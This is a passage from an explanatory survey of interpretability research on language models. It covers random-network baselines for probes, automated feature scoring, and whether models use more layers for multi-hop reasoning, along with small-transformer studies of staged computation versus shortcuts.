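A probe on the trained model scores 0.30 above chance, but 0.24 of that gain is available without training. Only the remaining 0.06 is evidence of a learned relation. The trained model may also compute a property that a random network happens to preserve, in which case the probe cannot distinguish the two.

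Random networks also vary, and one of them could reach 0.80 by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a test for this. The researcher builds B random networks, applies the same method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks score 0.80 or more, p = 4/101, or about 0.040. If none do, p = 1/101, or about 0.0099. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks, so 20 networks are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 (1/21 is about 0.048). The p-value measures how unusual the score is among random networks, not the size of the gain, which is 0.06 in both cases.

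Testing every layer requires more random networks or a different comparison. With 28 layers, a simple correction divides the threshold by 28, to about 0.0018, which requires at least 559 random networks. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer networks, and it is fair because the best layer is selected in both cases.

Random weights are only one kind of null model, and the right choice depends on the question:

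| Null model | What a higher score for the trained model suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training made the property easier to read |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The trained layers added something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | That block's training matters |
| An early training checkpoint | Later training made a difference |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations. These would show whether a method depends on particular coordinates, but they are little use for ordinary linear probes, which can learn the rotated directions just as well.

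### Sentiment, grammar and location

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

For language models, the paper compares trained networks with 100 random versions on three tasks:

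| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All layers better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | All layers better | Only middle layers significantly better |
| Location of places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even in the embeddings | Later layers significantly better |

A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because words such as "awful" and "wonderful" reveal much of a review's sentiment, and the network preserves enough of the difference between them for the probe to use. The researchers averaged the activations over all of a review's tokens, which included these words. Their probes, trained and tested on 1,000 sentences, could not establish that BERT had learned anything about sentiment, though it may have, since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

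In the part-of-speech test, the middle layers contained more information than random networks preserved, but this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over guessing. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since a word's embedding already holds a lot of information about whether the word is a noun or a verb.

The location test measured only the effect of training the layers, because the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from its name. In the embeddings, it already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. At the last layer, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. The standard deviation here is the spread among random networks, which can be tiny, so even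 a small improvement can be statistically certain.

None of these tasks involves comparing two items. A random network might do worse on a relation such as whether a tractor belongs on a farm, since neither word alone determines the answer. The paper similarly recommends testing a property that a probe can't read linearly from the tokens. Bogdan did not run a random network, so we don't know how much of the peak at layer 11 depends on training.

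### Automated scores for features

The same problem affects methods that look for features without labeled data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. There are usually too many features for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model describe each one from texts that activate it. They then test whether a model can use the description to tell which marked words activate the feature.

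Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was narrow in the largest models and wider in the smallest. But scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so the test can detect features with no stable connection to the text.

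A feature that is active only on the word "spider" is easy to describe, and a random network can provide one because it receives a consistent vector for each word. To separate such features from more general ones, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens:

entropy = −Σ p_i · log2 p_i

Here p_i is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token i. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "spider" and 2 for one that responds equally to "spider", "ant", "crab" and "beetle". In trained models, the entropy of features increased with depth. In random networks, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

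This is better evidence of learned structure than the description scores, because it distinguishes the two kinds of network. But high entropy doesn't by itself show abstraction, because it was also high when the embeddings were noise, since a feature then responds to unrelated tokens. Rising entropy is informative only together with a good description of what the tokens have in common.

### Interventions on the middle layers

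Even with better controls on a probe, showing that the model uses the relation still requires an intervention. Diera and Scherp took the sparse autoencoder features that their probe weighted most heavily and added them to activations for unrelated word pairs. In Llama, this raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the chosen relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Adding the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. But because they selected the features using the probe and measured the change in the probe's answer, not the model's, the experiment shows which features the probe relies on but not whether the model relies on them too.

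Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, changed the models' own computation. They first looked for the layers that turn particular words into an abstract rule. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA. The researchers trained a probe to name the rule using one set of words and tested it on another set with no words in common. The probe read only what one layer added to the residual stream:

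Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l

A probe on the whole stream may still find a rule many layers after the layer that wrote it, but a probe on each layer's additions will find it only where a layer writes something related to it. The rule was easiest to read from the middle layers' additions, where the visible word's identity was harder to read.

Because the vocabularies are separate, the probe can't succeed merely by recognising words. A comparison with random networks is still needed, because even a random network mixes the words of a sequence, and two copies of the same word add up to a longer vector than two different words do. Some information about repetition could therefore survive without any learned rule.

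For the interventions, the researchers subtracted what one layer had written from the input of a later layer. They then measured how much the later layer's own addition changed, relative to its normal length:

disturbance = |Δ_l − Δ_l'| / |Δ_l|

Here Δ_l' is the later layer's addition after the edit. If it normally has a length of 10 and the edit changes it by a vector of length 4, the disturbance is 0.4. Removing the contributions of middle layers usually caused the largest disturbances. But this measure doesn't adjust for the length of the vector removed, so a layer may seem important only because it adds a long vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the disturbance is due to length alone.

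In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B after ranking them by how strongly each appeared to combine information. The ranking used the size of each head's output as a model generated answers. Accuracy fell most when they started with the heads that combined the most information, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed heads that mainly preserved information.

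The comparison with random heads shows that the damage depended on which heads were removed. A stricter control would take the random heads from the same layers, because the heads that combine information are concentrated in the middle of the network, where removing any head may be more harmful. The ranking came from school mathematics problems on which the models wrote out their answers, so it provides little evidence about relations in a single pass. The tests also do not replace one rule with another and check whether the model's output changes to match. Zhang and colleagues found the same overall pattern in five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but acknowledge that they have not identified the algorithm the middle layers carry out.

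### A relation that the question doesn't need

Shu isolated a single relation in sentences such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue". Let a be 1 if Lina is red and −1 if she is blue, and let b be the same for Niko. The four combinations give four activations, which can be written as

h = μ + a·A + b·B + a·b·I

The vector μ is the average, A depends on Lina's colour, and B depends on Niko's. The product a·b is 1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ, so the term I represents the relation between them.

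This separates a relation between two items from the presence of both. If one entry of the activation is 4 when both items are red, 2 when one is red, and 0 when neither is, then A and B are both 1 and I is 0. Attention could produce this pattern by adding a trace of each colour. If the entry is instead 3 when the colours match and 1 when they differ, then A and B are 0 and I is 1. Adding separate traces of the two colours can't produce this second pattern.

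Shu measured I as a share of the variation due to A, B and I together, at the name in the question:

| Model | Lower layer | Middle layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9% (layer 2) | 49% (layer 6) | 59% (layer 10) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% (layer 5) | 82% (layer 14) | 69% (layer 23) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% (layer 3) | 65% (layer 8) | 42% (layer 13) |

Random layers could also create some interaction between the colours, because they are non-linear. But depth alone doesn't explain the rise, because when Shu applied the same measure to sentences that tested grammatical number, the share stayed below 10% at every depth measured.

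The relation forms later than the traces of the separate colours, as we would expect from staged computation, but the model doesn't need it to answer the question. It can report Lina's colour without checking whether it matches Niko's. Shu found that most of the relation's signal was the same whichever person the question was about. The signal was also equally strong when the sentences gave both colours and shapes and the question was about the other property. In Qwen2.5, it accounted for 59% of the variation in both cases. The model apparently makes the comparison whether or not it needs the result.

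Much of the signal also seems to come from repeated words. When Shu used different words for the same category, so that a match no longer repeated a word, the share fell from 48% to 6% in Qwen2.5 and from 56% to 8% in Llama. On these reworded sentences, a direction learned from the original sentences distinguished matches from mismatches with 58% accuracy in Qwen2.5 and 64% in Llama, and was at chance in GPT-2.

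The output does depend on the relation, since putting back a direction learned from other names restored the output better than a reversed or random direction did. But the effect was very small. The largest advantage, over the reversed direction in Llama, was about 0.012 logits, which changes the odds between two answers by roughly 1%. The edit affected one position in one layer's attention output, so copies of the relation elsewhere may have made up for some of the loss. Opposing effects in later layers may also have hidden part of the loss. In Llama, paths through a selected group of late attention layers shifted the output in one direction, and paths that also passed through late MLPs cancelled almost half of that shift.

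## Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model works through a chain of facts one hop at a time, each hop has to happen in higher layers than the one before, so longer chains should need more layers. Suppose a 40-layer model starts the first hop at layer 8 and spends five layers on each hop. It would finish a two-hop question at layer 17 and a six-hop question at layer 37. The model runs all 40 layers in both cases, so researchers have to measure which layers affect the answer, and their findings depend heavily on the method they use.

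### What layers do on ordinary text

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed a general division of labour, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine word fragments and neighbouring words into units, such as a full name | Attention favours the previous five tokens |
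| Feature engineering | Build up properties of the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words appear from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them |

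These are stages in the loose sense of broad jobs that the network does for every token, not the individual hops needed to answer a question. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and that averages over a million tokens can hide what happens to a particular kind of token.

The proposal came from two tests: the researchers deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. Except at the ends of the network, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swaps did less harm than deletions. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined Pythia's predictions, but not GPT-2's.

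This robustness is compatible with staged computation. Suppose one band of layers identifies the spider and another band, six layers higher, looks up how many legs it has. The second band needs the first band's result, and swapping two neighbouring layers still leaves the bands in the right order. Predicting most words in ordinary text also doesn't require chaining facts, so an edit could ruin multi-hop answers while barely changing average performance.

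Another general change affects when the logit lens can read an answer. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to 1,000 text sequences in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. In the lower layers, the lens mostly returned the input token at each position, and it switched to the next token only at around layer 17. At the word "chord" in one text, it returned "chord" up to layer 9, "itself" from layer 11 to 17, and the correct next word, "into", from layer 18. An answer may therefore become readable only about two-thirds of the way through the layers, even if the model computed it earlier.

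### Smaller contributions in the second half

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the prediction about harder problems directly. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of their measurements used 10 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They began by comparing the length of the vector each layer adds with the length of the residual stream it receives:

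relative contribution = |a_l + m_l| / |h_l|

This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Part of the drop occurs because the stream's vector gets longer as layers add to it. A layer that always adds a vector of length 5 has a relative contribution of 0.5 when the stream has length 10, but only 0.1 when it has length 50. A small addition can still matter if later layers respond to its direction.

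The direction of the additions also changed near the middle. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each addition and the stream, which is negative when a layer removes existing content, positive when it strengthens that content, and zero when it writes something new. Layers in much of the first half mostly removed content, and those in the second half mostly strengthened it. As Csordás and colleagues note, this measure can miss new features if a layer writes them while also strengthening or removing old ones.

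### Skipping a layer

To see which layers build on one another, the researchers skipped one layer, s, and measured how much the addition of each later layer l changed:

effect of s on l = |(h_(l+1) − h_l) − (h'_(l+1) − h'_l)| / |h_(l+1) − h_l|

Here h is the stream in the normal run and h' is the stream in the run without layer s. If layer l adds (3, 4) in the normal run and (3, 1) when layer s is skipped, the change has length 3 and the normal addition has length 5, so the effect is 0.6.

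In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, but it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The layers in the second half therefore mattered for the prediction but worked mostly independently of one another. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

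Under the logit lens, the residual stream also began to approach the final prediction near the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the prediction of the current token and doesn't compute results that the model reuses.

The value recorded for each pair of layers is the largest effect on any token in any prompt, because a layer might matter only in rare cases. One unusual token can therefore produce a high value, which makes high values less informative. Low values are more convincing because even the strongest effect was small, although the 10 prompts may not have included the rare cases.

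Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the pattern in which the second half of a network makes only minor adjustments. All its layers contributed substantially, and the early ones seemed to collect information without building on each other's results from earlier positions. The model began to combine information across positions only at around layer 40.

### Erasing tokens and averaging over layers

Residual erasure tests how deep into the network the information at a given token is still needed. It replaces the residual stream at one position and layer with an average over many texts, then measures the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens. If erasing a number at layer 30 doesn't change these probabilities, no later layer needs to read the number from that position.

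Csordás and colleagues found that all the numbers in a sum with several steps stayed important until about the middle of the network, then lost their importance together. If the model computed the sum in stages, the numbers for the later steps might have stayed important through more layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the network again had little effect. The researchers infer that the model doesn't compose the steps.

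That inference is too strong, because erasure shows when information has left a position, not when the model uses it. Attention could copy every number to the last token by layer 40, and later layers could then add them in order at that position. Erasing the original numbers after layer 40 would have no effect, whether or not later layers still had to add them.

The depth score summarises a whole question in one number. Let e_l be the importance of layer l, measured by its effect on later positions:

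depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score is higher when the important layers lie higher up. Csordás and colleagues computed it for the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 examples per level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

The depth score is an average, so it can stay the same when the range of layers widens or narrows. A short chain that uses layers 11 to 30 equally scores 20.5, and so does a long chain that uses layers 6 to 35 equally, even though it uses ten more layers. The score also covers several positions in the answer. If the answer includes written working, each token may need only one step, however hard the problem is.

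### A stretched version of a smaller model

Deeper models could use their extra layers for computations that shallower models have too few layers to perform. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that, if so, layers with the same index should hold similar contents in a shallower and a deeper model, and the deeper model's extra layers should add something new.

Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. The maps predicted the larger model best when the two layers were at the same relative depth. For example, layer 14 of the small model would match layer 24 of the large one. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

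The comparison covers only one pair of models. A linear map could also predict most of a layer's activation and still miss a small component that affects the model's answers. The J-space, for example, is only a small part of the residual stream, yet edits to it change multi-hop answers.

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after they controlled for width. Deeper models might do better by taking smaller, more precise steps, without any new kind of computation.

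### Effective depth on easy and hard tests

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these measurements to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer where a model passes from building features to refining its prediction, and they locate it in three ways:

- the cosine similarity between the layers' additions and the stream turns from negative to positive
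- the KL divergence between the logit lens reading and the final output falls below half its maximum
- the top five tokens under the logit lens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3

They compared HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a text, with GSM8K and AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong school students. The table gives the effective depth, in layers, of two base models.

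| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B (48 layers) | Cosine similarity | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 14B | KL divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| 14B | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 32B (64 layers) | Cosine similarity | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| 32B | KL divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| 32B | Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models don't use more layers for harder problems. Measured by cosine similarity, the change came three layers later on mathematics than on HellaSwag. But it came no later on contest problems than on school problems, so the subject may matter more than the difficulty. Models that had learned to write long chains of thought showed no greater effective depth than the models they came from. Their better reasoning seems to come from the longer text rather than from deeper computation on each token.

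The measures are unstable, as the researchers acknowledge. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the KL measure put the effective depth at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME. Even a stable measure would show only where the building phase ends, not how many steps it contains, so a model that did one lookup before layer 30 would score the same as a model that did four.

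### Family stories with 2 to 10 hops

Curth and colleagues replied to both studies in April 2026, using a task that let them set the number of hops. Each story gives a chain of family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always one of 14 single-token relations, so the model has to produce it in one pass. The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops.

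In every model, the logit lens began to give family relations high probability about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer whatever the length of the story. In four larger ones (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), it started to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones, as staged computation predicts.

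The researchers also changed one relation in a story and used activation patching to follow the information. In longer stories, the information left the changed word at lower layers. It also tended to reach the last token at lower layers, except when the stories contained a wider mix of relations. So the models seem to spread a longer chain over more layers partly by starting earlier. An average such as the depth score can miss this change.

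But a problem with more hops doesn't necessarily take more steps. For the chain wife, son, son, brother, brother, a model could count one generation down for each "son" and none for the other relations, then answer "grandson" because the total is two and the person is male. Attention can add up these counts in parallel, so ten relations need no more layers than two relations do. Counting generations doesn't distinguish a son from a nephew, but it narrows the choice. The stories also cover only three generations, so long ones contain many siblings, and adding a sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged. Parallel counting and the extra siblings would both weaken the link between hops and depth, even in a model that works in stages.

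In Phi-4-Reasoning, the last layers made the answers much worse. On 10-hop stories, its accuracy under the logit lens was as high as 50% in intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, where the top token was often a run of underscores. Guessing at random among the seven relations of the right sex would be correct about 14% of the time, so the middle layers held information about the answer. Curth and colleagues suspect the prompt was partly responsible, because the model was trained for a chat format that they didn't use. The model may have worked out the relation and then predicted that a blank would come next, so accuracy at the output can understate what a single pass computes.

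### Clearer effects after fine-tuning

The results became more consistent when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. They replaced the names with labels such as "Person3" in random order, so that a model couldn't memorise who was related to whom. They trained one group of models with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and the other with LoRA, which trains small additions to chosen weight matrices, here only those in attention.

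With full fine-tuning, accuracy rose at higher layers for longer chains, especially in the larger models, while with LoRA it rose at similar layers for all lengths. Patching showed that, in both groups, the models began to combine information across tokens at lower layers and finished at higher ones when chains were longer. This process spanned much more of the network with full fine-tuning.

The fully fine-tuned models, however, lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, whereas the LoRA models kept both their language ability and accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its layers for ten hops has none left for more. They also suggest that ordinary language use limits how many layers are available for reasoning, since some have to assemble words and others have to prepare the output.

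Csordás and colleagues saw a similar contrast. Small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for deeper calculations, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect, limited to the last one or two tokens before the prediction.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both main studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its depth score stayed flat as problems got harder on MATH and MQuAKE, but on family stories, its answers to easier problems became readable several layers earlier than its answers to harder ones.

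The measures are a more likely cause. Curth and colleagues point out that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens, most of which may need no reasoning. The depth score also counts only effects on later positions. In a single-pass answer, the model may combine the facts at the last token, and the score would miss that work because it affects only the next word.

Both sets of results are consistent with a network that carries out steps in order within its first half. In experiments by Biran and colleagues, when Llama 3 8B answered two-hop questions correctly, both the bridge and the answer became decodable, on average, before the middle of the network, so the second half may only have refined the prediction. A flat depth score would also be unsurprising if a second hop takes only a few layers and the model uses its other layers the same way on every question.

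Some ordered computations finish later. In Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results of the sum became usable only in the last third of the network. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that the second half of the network only refines, though it comes from one kind of problem in a different model.

### Depth that varies between tokens

Some of the clearest differences in depth are between individual words rather than whole problems. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that predictions in early layers tend to be frequent words, which later layers replace with words that suit the context. Predictions of grammatical words such as "the" settle in early layers, while content words, recalled facts and reasoning need more layers.

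Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned this into a score for written reasoning. For each token, they find the first layer at which the logit lens reading comes close to the final prediction, and they call the token "deep-thinking" if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. In one example, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while answers and tokens after "+" or "=" settled late.

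Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.687 across 32 combinations of model and test, and was negative in only two. But each correlation compares just five groups of responses, and correctness doesn't measure difficulty. If harder questions produced both more deep-thinking tokens and more mistakes, the correlation would tend to be negative. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the score flags a large share of all tokens, so it discriminates poorly on its own. A token can also settle late because the model is putting a stored fact into words, as with the atomic number of magnesium.

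In chess, the required skill and the difficulty of the problem can vary separately. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, a model that takes a player's rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted influence over the choice of move to attention heads that were, on average, 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper. The shift was small but went in the same direction at all 18 steps. Puzzle difficulty did not predict the size of the shift. A model can therefore change how deep its computation goes to suit the required output without using deeper layers for harder positions.

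### Networks with stronger late layers

Late layers may be weak partly because of the usual design, in which every layer adds its output to a single stream. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with ten different designs on the same data and applied the layer-skipping measure of Csordás and colleagues. In the last three quarters of 32-layer networks, they counted the pairs of layers with an effect above 0.45. They also counted the pairs for which swapping the two layers changed prediction loss by more than 15%.

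| Design | Strong effect when skipped | Strong effect when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1% | 8% |
| Several parallel streams (HC) | 7% | 35% |
| Each layer chooses a mix of all earlier outputs (Full AttnRes) | 16% | 46% |

The two newer designs also improved with depth when the parameter count stayed at about 400 million. Going from 16 layers to 32 narrower ones lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699 with parallel streams and from 2.751 to 2.718 with mixing, but raised the standard design's loss from 2.759 to 2.782.

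Training can affect how much a model uses its later layers, even with the usual residual stream. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found that models use their later layers more fully if they start shallow and gain layers during training.

Wang and colleagues note that related designs are now used in large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, so measurements on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 may not carry over to them. Two modified versions, Block AttnRes and mHC, showed no consistent gain from depth. Stronger links between layers also don't establish that a model uses more layers for harder questions. Testing that would require running the family stories, or another task with a known number of steps, on networks of each design.

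## How training produces stages or shortcuts, and how many steps depth allows

Researchers rarely know which algorithm a large language model ought to use, so they also train small transformers on artificial tasks whose steps they know in advance. One such task gives the model a chain of signs and asks for the last value:

a = +1, b = −a, c = +b, d = −c

A model can follow the chain link by link, finding b = −1, c = −1 and d = +1. It can also ignore the order and count the minus signs; there are two, an even number, so the answer is +1. Small transformers learn to count the signs. Both methods give the right answer for every chain of this kind, so more training data never pushes the model to follow the links.

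### Why the count wins

One attention layer can do the counting, because attention adds up information from all positions at once. Following the links takes several layers that depend on each other. A layer that computes b reduces the model's error only if later layers already use b, and they can't learn to use b until an earlier layer computes it.

Researchers prevent a model from solving the task by counting moves by making the order matter. For example, an equilateral triangle has six symmetries, which are three rotations (including the one that leaves it unchanged) and three flips. Rotating and then flipping gives a different result from flipping and then rotating, so the number of each move doesn't determine the outcome. For a sequence of six moves, a model can reuse a 36-entry table that combines two moves at a time, or memorise one table with 6⁶ = 46,656 entries, one for each possible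 sequence.

Counting still helps a little, since the number of flips shows whether the result is a rotation or a flip. This raises a guess from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3. He and colleagues found the same kind of partial shortcut in larger sets of moves. They trained four-layer transformers to combine 128 moves without written reasoning:

| Set of 60 moves | What counting reveals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
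| Order never matters (Z60) | The whole answer | 1 |
| Order matters for part of the answer (A4 × Z5) | 15 groups of 4 candidates | 1/4 |
| Order matters throughout (A5) | Nothing | 1/60 |

A network of fixed depth could in principle always answer correctly on the second set, but in training it learned only the part that can be computed by counting.

If we know the algorithm, we also know the latest layer by which each intermediate result must exist. If an eight-layer model carries out six steps, one per layer, it must have the first result by layer 3. If the answer is already readable after layer 4, the model can't have computed it in six consecutive steps. Deleting a result at the latest layer by which it must exist should make the answer wrong, but deleting it after later layers have used it should have no effect. If the model uses a memorised table instead, neither deletion should change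 the answer, so only the first deletion distinguishes the two methods.

### Small models that work in stages

In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues studied a transformer trained to find paths through trees. It used backward chaining, starting at the goal and moving up about one level of the tree per layer. This direction is easier because each point in a tree has only one parent, whereas a search from the top has to choose between branches.

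In May 2026, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, reported a model with exactly one step per layer. Their task was to multiply 16 signs hidden among 30 inputs, without knowing which 16 mattered. The steps form a tree, in which 16 signs give 8 products of pairs, then 4, then 2, then 1. The trained model had four layers, and each computed one level. At each point in the tree, attention put about half its weight on each of two signs and so averaged them. The average is 0 if the signs differ, and 1 or −1 if they match. A function φ then turns the average into the product:

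φ(0) = −1, φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1

Training began with all the intermediate products visible in the text. The researchers then blanked out one level per phase, until the model had to produce them all internally. After this training, the model got every test input right. The researchers prove that the number of examples this method needs grows only as a polynomial in the number of inputs. An earlier theorem shows that, with so few examples, gradient-based training of limited precision on final answers alone can't do better than chance.

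But the researchers also built the levels into the network. Fixed gates let each layer write only at its own level of the tree, and an attention mask hid positions at the same level or above. The function φ was fixed as well, so no layer could multiply more than two signs at once. The product of 16 signs depends only on how many are negative, so a more flexible MLP could have counted the negative signs once attention had found the right inputs. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a staged solution, but not that ordinary training would find it.

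*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, November 2026) described a less constrained case. The training sentences came from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. In the simplest version, every symbol expands into three symbols at the next level, so each sentence has 27 tokens. The model had to predict the last token from the other 26. The two tokens just before it narrow the choice from eight candidates to about two, and hidden symbols at higher levels of the grammar narrow it further.

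Parley trained a three-layer transformer on these sentences and fitted a probe after each layer to predict the last token. After layer 1, the probe did about as well as possible using only the lowest level of rules. After layer 2, it matched the best prediction from two levels, and after layer 3, the best from all three.

This match between layers and levels disappeared when symbols could expand into two or three others, which required the model to work out where each group began and ended. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract hidden symbol became readable only around the middle layers, and the second half of the layers gradually improved the prediction. Parley could not get a three-layer network to learn this version fully. Parley used probes without interventions, so later layers may not use what the probes found.

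Early in training, the models relied on the last few tokens and used only their first layers. Later, they learned to represent the higher levels of the grammar, and each new level lowered the prediction error.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) shows how much this gradual route can matter. The task was to follow chains such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", with several chains mixed together so that the model could not just pick the only number. Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers to give only the end of a three-link chain, and all of them failed. When the target included every item along the chain, models with enough layers learned the task, always starting with the earliest items.

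In a 24-layer model trained on four-link chains, little happened for 450 passes through the data. Then heads in layers 14 and 21 began to retrieve the first item. Soon after, a head in layer 22 began to retrieve the second item, and heads in layers 23 and 24 the third and fourth, each reusing the heads below it. The intermediate targets seem to solve the problem that layers are useless without one another, because each new head reduces the error as soon as it appears.

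### Memorising first and composing later

Facts stored in a model's weights raise the same difficulty. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts and two-hop questions about them. The models memorised the training questions early but began to answer new ones correctly only after much longer training, a delay known as grokking. Whether they learned to answer new questions depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts in the training data.

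*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated this setup in August 2026 with an eight-layer transformer and 40,000 invented facts. Training included every fact by itself, plus 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only by themselves. The table shows the results on new questions. The last column is for a modified model that runs the same four layers twice.

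| First hop used in training questions | Second hop used in training questions | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect, after a delay | 100% |
| No | Yes | Partial, later still | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

To explain the delay, the researchers replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with the same entity's vector from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, because the model represented the entity differently in each context. The vectors gradually became interchangeable, and accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. Once the vectors are interchangeable, a second hop that works with one of them can work with all of them.

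The failures in the last two rows have a different cause. When the model answers a one-hop question, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. For these questions, a linear map could predict the final state almost perfectly from layer 5. The upper layers therefore never learn to retrieve the fact. The second hop of a two-hop question fails because it has to happen in these upper layers, while the fact is stored in lower layers that have already run.

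Looping addresses this because both hops then use the same stored facts. Training the upper layers of the ordinary model on single facts presented as internal vectors, without any two-hop questions, also improved results. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped model scored 79% when only the second hop was missing from the training questions and 66% when both hops were. The mismatch may also contribute to the failures of large models fine-tuned on two invented facts.

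### A direct link that looks like composition

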